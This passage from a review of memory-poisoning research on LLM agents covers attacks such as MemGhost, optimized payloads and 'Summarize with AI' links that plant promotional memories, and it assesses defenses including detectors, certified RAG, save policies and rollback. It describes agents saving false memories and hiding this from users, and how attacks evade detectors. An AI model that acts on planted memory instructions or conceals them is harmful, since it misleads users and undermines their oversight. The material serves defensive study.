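| Mem0 | Facts extracted from sessions | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | Extracted facts linked to the original sessions | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Four of the five systems stored the poison almost every time, so the differences between them arise after storage. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the poison word for word but left it out of the facts it returned to the agent. Even when poison reached the agent's context, the agent acted on it in only about a quarter of tasks, and in 14% with Mem0.

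Letta's two behavioral figures are unusually close together. Few runs were affected, but those that were seem to have gone wrong in most of their later tasks. This would fit a system that loads its core memory in every session, because poison stored there comes back each time.

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which poison can reach a later session. In persistence, the agent retrieves an entry from the session in which the poison arrived. In propagation, it retrieves a newer entry that also contains the poison. For example, an agent that follows a false preference may save a record of what it did, and that record can mislead it again. Depending on the memory system, agents retrieved at least one such newer entry in 18% to 40% of the sessions in which they retrieved poison. Deleting only the original entry would have left these newer entries in memory.

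Yang and colleagues also used an optimizer to tune the payload for each memory system. This increased the share of later tasks affected, from a gain of about 2 percentage points on Graphiti to about 31 on Letta. Propagation also became more common. The optimizer worked with GPT-5.6-Luna, and the researchers then tried the same payloads on three other models. The figures below give the share of later tasks affected.

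| Memory system | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 24.0% | 28.9% | 33.9% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 4.9% | 35.3% | 15.1% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 2.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 48.7% | 38.8% | 31.7% |

Graphiti ranked lowest with every model, but the order of the other memory systems varied by model. With Letta, GPT-5.4-mini received poison in 82% of later tasks and acted on it in only 5%, but with Memora it was the most easily misled of the four models. A security test of a model with one memory system is therefore of little use in predicting how it will behave with another.

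Filling the memory with earlier conversations weakened the attack, as legitimate records had weakened MINJA. The poison affected no more than 5.3% of later tasks on any system, but it affected at least one later task in 45% of runs with Memora, 31% with A-MEM, 22% with Mem0 and 13% with Graphiti. It affected no later tasks with Letta, apparently because the poison rarely reached the core memory.

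Tuning content for one stage of an attack can make it less likely to succeed at another. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, examined four earlier attacks on four memory systems. Making the content easier to retrieve reduced write success from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory systems also rewrote what they saved, which lowered retrieval success from 93.1% for the original text to 77.9% for the stored version. An attacker needs wording that works at every stage, which is easier to find with a practice copy of the agent.

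### One email to a personal agent

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a practice copy for MemGhost, the attack in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. The attacker sends one email to someone whose agent reads their mail, and gets no feedback. The attack fully succeeds only if the agent saves the false memory, its visible reply doesn't hint at this to the user, and the memory changes the agent's behavior in a later session. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to write these emails, rewarding it when the practice agent saved the memory without revealing it.

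The test used 56 cases held out from training. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the full attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the agent checked the mail on its own schedule and in 75.0% when the user asked it to. On an agent built with the Claude Code SDK and running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 71.4% and 48.2%. Hand-written injection commands never succeeded on either setup, so an agent that resists crude commands won't necessarily resist trained ones.

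The OpenClaw result is far higher than MPBench's figures for the same agent, which reach about 9% at most. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues trained MemGhost to get its entries into memory files that, by their account, OpenClaw loads in every session. Dash and colleagues instead describe OpenClaw's memory as purely search-based. File loading can't be the whole explanation, because the scheduled attack still succeeded in 85.7% of cases after Zhang and colleagues replaced the files with Mem0. Their choice of test cases probably contributed too, since they drew them only from the 108 of 200 candidates in which a directly planted memory changed the behavior of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4.

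The attack depends heavily on the user not asking what the agent did. When the request to check the mail also told the agent to report its actions, full success on OpenClaw fell to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and its later behavior changed in 48.2%. The agent's report gives the user a chance to notice the false memory, but someone still has to delete it.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated a weakness in real agent software without harming anyone, because they ran every test in an isolated environment with invented users. Each test began with a clean workspace, so there were no older memories to compete with the false one, as there were in tests where other attacks were weakened. They also assumed that the email had already passed any spam filter.

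### Attempts against products in use

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were already trying to plant entries in the memories of commercial AI assistants. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that attempted this. All were real businesses, in fields including finance, health and law, and they used the technique for promotion. Freely available tools had made it easy to adopt.

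The prompts were hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in. Along with a request to summarize the page, it contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favor it in future. Because the instruction arrives as if the user had typed it, the assistant has less reason to suspect it than it would if the same text appeared in an email or a web page.

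Microsoft demonstrated the method on a made-up website and showed the resulting entry in an assistant's saved memories. It did not report how many people clicked the real links, how many assistants saved entries from them, or how many later recommendations changed. It said only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier.

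The harms in Microsoft's report are hypothetical. In one example, an executive commits millions to a cloud provider on the advice of a poisoned assistant. The provider is fictitious and the researchers observed only the links, although Microsoft writes, "This isn't a thought experiment." The Microsoft Azure incident that Dash and colleagues cite appears to come from this report, which describes links aimed at several companies' assistants and no breach of Azure. Their Gemini and Amazon Bedrock examples come from publications by security researchers.

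## Defenses and how well they work

A defense can act when an agent reads new content, when it retrieves stored text and answers, or when it saves and maintains its memory. Some defenses sharply reduce attack success, but researchers have tested many of them only against attacks not designed to evade them. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and changes the attack to get around it, is a harder test.

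### Checking what the agent reads

Paraphrasing defends against texts that an attacker has fitted to an expected question. A language model rewords the user's question before the search, in the hope that the planted text will no longer rank near the top. When Zou and colleagues tried this against PoisonedRAG, behavioral success fell by only 6 to 12 percentage points across the three datasets and stayed at 79% or higher. Rewording has little effect because the retriever compares meanings, and the new question means nearly the same as the original.

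Another simple defense rejects text with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. This can catch strings of random characters, but PoisonedRAG's texts consist of an ordinary question and a fluent passage. Zou and colleagues found that a filter strict enough to catch most of them also flagged a large share of clean texts. They report calculating perplexity with cl100k_base, but this is a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and assigns no probabilities, so it's unclear what they measured.

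Chen and colleagues found that AgentPoison also withstood both defenses. Their trigger search penalizes improbable text, and requests containing the trigger were indistinguishable from normal requests in perplexity. Wang and colleagues report that MemPoison, their attack on agents that rewrite what they save, also remains effective against both defenses.

Prompt injection detectors look for hidden commands. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on MPBench as released, then retrained or adapted three for memory poisoning and retested them. In the table, "visible signs" again means commands or suspicious repetition.

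| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean inputs flagged | Caught, visible signs | Caught, no visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
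| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as the detector, did best overall, with a detection rate of 67.67%. However, about 60% of the attacks in that test had visible signs, and the rate would fall to 42.50% against an attacker who used only plausible falsehoods. DataFilter flagged clean inputs more often than poisoned ones.

In tests by Dash and colleagues, retraining more than doubled PIGuard's detection of attacks without visible signs and cut CommandSans's false alarms from 45% to under 9%. Even so, no detector caught half of the attacks without visible signs. Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining does not meaningfully improve detection, which slightly understates these gains.

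False alarms matter more when poison is rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 contains poison and PromptArmor checks 100,000 inputs. It would catch about 68 of the 100 poisoned inputs and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. A person reviewing its alarms would see roughly 15 false alarms for each real one.

Changing the tone of an attack can be enough to defeat PromptArmor. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra ran it with GPT-5.4-mini on emails that tried to plant false memories. It caught 85% of those written as orders but only 6% of those that made the same request politely or as a statement of fact.

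*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested plain false statements on Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi develops. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about past conversations, and added three false statements per question to the memory. One, for example, gave the user's number of Spotify playlists as 15 instead of 20. The false statements made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. Aegis screens new entries in four stages and caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but it accepted all 360 false statements. Karunanidhi points out that nothing in such a statement shows that it is false, so a filter needs an outside source to check it against.

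Developers can also prompt the model to reject memory-writing instructions in documents. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) used an optimizer to improve such a prompt. On attacks meant to change the assistant's behavior, the improved prompt held write success to 6.2% with Kimi-K2.6 and 0.4% with DeepSeek-v4. When the attack was allowed to adapt to that prompt, write success rose to 64.6% and 21.8%, respectively.

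The same researchers got better results from probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text). With as few as 125 training documents, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.95, meaning that a probe scores a randomly chosen poisoned document higher than a randomly chosen clean one more than 95% of the time. But AUROC does not specify the false-alarm rate at any particular threshold, and when poisoned documents are rare, that rate largely determines whether an operator can use the detector.

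### Retrieving and answering

If some poison gets through, a system can try to limit its effect on the answer. Retrieving more texts dilutes the poison but does not neutralize it. When Zou and colleagues increased the number of retrieved texts from 5 to 50, the five planted texts made up at most 10% of the total, but PoisonedRAG still succeeded in 41% of cases on HotpotQA. Checking whether retrieved texts are relevant does not stop the attack either, because the planted texts are relevant to the question. The black-box attack succeeded in 73% to 87% of cases against Self-RAG and CRAG, two systems that make this check.

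*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG. The model answers separately from each retrieved text, or each small group of texts, and the system then combines the answers. A planted text can therefore corrupt only its own group's answer.

A majority vote over five retrieved texts still gives the correct answer when two are poisoned, if every genuine text leads the model to the correct answer and every poisoned text leads it to the same false one. The correct answer wins 4 to 1 with one poisoned text and 3 to 2 with two, but loses with three. If all five are poisoned, no text supports the correct answer, so no way of counting the votes can recover it. In PoisonedRAG's attack on Natural Questions, nearly all the retrieved texts were poisoned.

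RobustRAG's guarantee can hold even when some genuine texts are unhelpful. If an attacker can insert k′ texts among the k retrieved, they push out at most the k′ lowest-ranked genuine texts, so the top k − k′ genuine texts remain. For a multiple-choice question, if the leading answer among those remaining texts is more than k′ votes ahead of the runner-up, the planted texts cannot change the result, even if the attacker knows the whole system.

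Free-form answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each text's answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that appear often enough. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing the retrieved texts. If all ten texts yield an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two answers, so a single poisoned text cannot introduce a new one. If five or fewer yield an answer, the threshold drops to one, and a single poisoned text can introduce a new keyword.

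Another version combines the model's predictions for each next token. The model reads each text separately, and the defense adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible token. No single text can add more than 1 to a token's total, which limits how far a poisoned text can shift that total.

Xiang and colleagues certify a test question by working through every outcome the attacker could cause and taking the worst. When one of ten retrieved texts was poisoned, they certified 69% to 71% accuracy on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on short answers, using Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten were poisoned. They also tested the defense directly against PoisonedRAG, with one planted text in ten. The keyword version of the defense cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 15% with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, a set of questions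 about current events.

The certificate describes performance on a test set. Calculating it requires the correct answer and a clean set of retrieved texts, so an operator cannot use it to certify a reply to a real user. The defense also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. It barely reduced accuracy on most question sets, but with Mistral-7B, scores for written biographies fell from 78.4 out of 100 to between 63.4 and 71.2.

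Answering from each text separately works for questions that several independent texts can answer. It works less well when the model must combine facts from different texts, a case that Xiang and colleagues leave to future work. Personal memory poses another problem, because an agent may have only one record of a fact, such as where a user wants invoices sent. If that record is false, there are no genuine records to outvote it.

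In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) try to detect poisoned answers rather than prevent them. Their system records the model's activations across all layers at the last token of the input. A neural network trained on correct and poisoned answers turns these activations into an embedding. The system then labels the answer as correct or poisoned, according to the labeled example with the nearest embedding.

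RevPRAG caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers across three datasets and five models, from GPT2-XL to Llama-3-8B. Its false alarm rate was mostly near 1% but reached 7% for one combination of dataset and model. If one answer in 1,000 were poisoned and the method had a 98% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, only about 9% of its alarms would be real. The method needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a closed model usually lack, and it does not supply a corrected answer.

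RevPRAG's training examples were either correct answers from accurate texts or the attacker's answers from poisoned texts. They did not include ordinary mistakes made from accurate texts, so it is hard to know how RevPRAG would classify those. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their code could lead to adaptive attacks but report no test against one.

### Deciding what to save

Dash and colleagues recommend that developers narrowly define what an agent may save, separate trusted sources from untrusted ones, and monitor stored entries. They tested none of these measures. The gap between OpenClaw and HERMES is only indirect evidence for a narrow save policy, because the two agents also differ in other ways.

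Torres and colleagues did test a save policy. Their defense, AM-Sentry, has three levels of strictness and an optional screen that checks memories again when the agent retrieves them. The strictest level uses a language model to score each proposed memory on seven points, from 0 for unsafe to 1 for safe. AM-Sentry rejects the memory if its score for potential harm is below 0.6. Otherwise it calculates

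F = 0.6C + 0.4N

C averages the scores for sensitivity and source trust. N averages the scores for four less important criteria: whether the entry contradicts other memories, whether it gives instructions, whether anyone could verify it, and whether it has a clear future use. AM-Sentry rejects the memory if F is below 0.4. A second language model then checks for signs that an injected instruction misled the first.

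The weights give the source little influence. An email from an unknown sender scores 0 for source trust, but if it touches on nothing sensitive it scores 1 on that point, so C is 0.5 and contributes 0.30 to F. A full score on one of the four lesser points raises F to 0.40, which is enough to pass. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the first model's judgment of whether the memory could do harm.

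The researchers tested AM-Sentry by sending false claims by email and calendar invitation to agents with five different memory systems. Without a defense, write success averaged about 98% and behavioral success about 60%. The strictest policy reduced write success to an average of 15% with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash. It was still 77% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which may be because the defense relies on the model's judgment. Adding the retrieval screen reduced the full attack's success rate to below 12% with the three stronger models and to 20% with Llama.

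The measured loss of usefulness was small. With the memory system A-Mem, most models' F1 scores, which rate from 0 to 1 how closely an answer matches a reference, fell by 0.01 to 0.04 under the strictest policy or with the screen. Scores fell further for some other combinations, particularly those using Llama. The test covered a simulated office week with only 32 emails and calendar events, so it may understate the loss for agents that learn a lot from outside documents. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and did not test AM-Sentry against an adaptive attacker.

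User approval is another way to control what an agent saves. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes VerificAgent, in which people check proposed memories before the system stores them permanently. A user could easily spot a wrong address for invoices, but would find it harder to spot a false technical fact or to review dozens of requests a day.

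### Tracking and comparing entries

Provenance labels let an agent give less weight to a stranger's email than to the user's own words. Aegis does this by ranking memories on a weighted sum of their similarity to the query and the trust level of their source. With the weights Karunanidhi's company shipped, a source's trust level could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175. He had worded the false statements like the expected questions, which raised their similarity by 0.32, so the defense had no measurable effect.

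Giving trust more weight raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a version of the test where most untrusted memories were harmless. But an untrusted memory now lost 0.245 points, and similarity could contribute at most 0.45, so it needed a lead of about 0.54 in similarity to outrank a trusted one. When the correct evidence came from untrusted sources, the agent retrieved none of it for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

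Karunanidhi concludes that this kind of scoring has no usable setting under the conditions he measured. He suggests limiting how many retrieved memories may come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering their scores, but has not built this. Sunil and colleagues had a similar problem using trust scores to protect a medical agent. Depending on the threshold, their filter could block every entry or miss subtle attacks.

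A label also has to be correct and stay attached to the information. Louck (2026), whose argument Karunanidhi summarizes, shows how an attacker can make untrusted information look trusted. The agent may summarize a stranger's email and label the summary as its own work, or a trusted tool may repeat the email's claims. Louck proposes TMA-NM, a system that ties an entry's authority to its authenticated origin, however often the agent rewrites the entry. Louck supports the design with machine-checked proofs, but they assume that the software identifies the origin correctly. That would be harder with the "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found, because their instructions appear to come from the user.

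Some systems restrict how untrusted information can influence an agent. CaMeL, which Lin and colleagues describe, separates the agent's program of actions from the data it reads. This could stop an agent from sending invoices to an address found in a stranger's email, but not from giving a wrong answer based on a false fact, since, as Karunanidhi notes, such an attack does not interfere with the program of actions.

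Consistency checks compare memories with one another. A-MemGuard retrieves several related memories, has the model reason from each independently, and treats disagreement as a sign of poison. It saves the attacks it detects as lessons. Torres and colleagues object that this method does not suit factual memories, because a fact contains no line of reasoning to compare. The check is also weak if the agent has only one relevant memory, or if most of the relevant ones are false.

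### Repairing a poisoned memory

Deleting a poisoned entry leaves behind any entries the agent derived from it. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment by Shang and colleagues (2026) in which agents learned new skills from old ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it, and required perfect knowledge of which skills came from which.

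LinEra, a system by Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), records these dependencies as the agent writes. It treats everything the model could see while writing an entry as a source of that entry, and deleting a source makes all entries derived from it unreadable. This is thorough but can destroy a lot of legitimate memory. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of derived memories when the agent had summarized whole sessions. The F1 score for answering questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100 before the agent rebuilt the lost entries.

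When the agent summarized only four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of derived memories, and F1 fell from 31.8 to 30.7. Summarizing fewer turns at a time made repair much less damaging and, in this test, also gave better answers before anything was deleted.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes DREAM, a repair method that looks for poison in the memory itself. DREAM weakly reactivates stored memories, checks their responses for abnormal patterns, then suppresses the suspicious memories and strengthens the rest. The paper reports that DREAM cut the success of backdoor attacks by over 95% while keeping the agent useful, but claims only "competitive robustness" against injection attacks.

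An operator can restore the whole memory to an earlier snapshot instead of tracing individual poisoned entries. The operator must know roughly when the poison arrived, and the agent loses any legitimate information saved since the snapshot. ChronoMem, a rollback system that Lin and colleagues describe, can restore memory but generally cannot reverse actions the agent has taken outside it, such as sending an email or making a payment.
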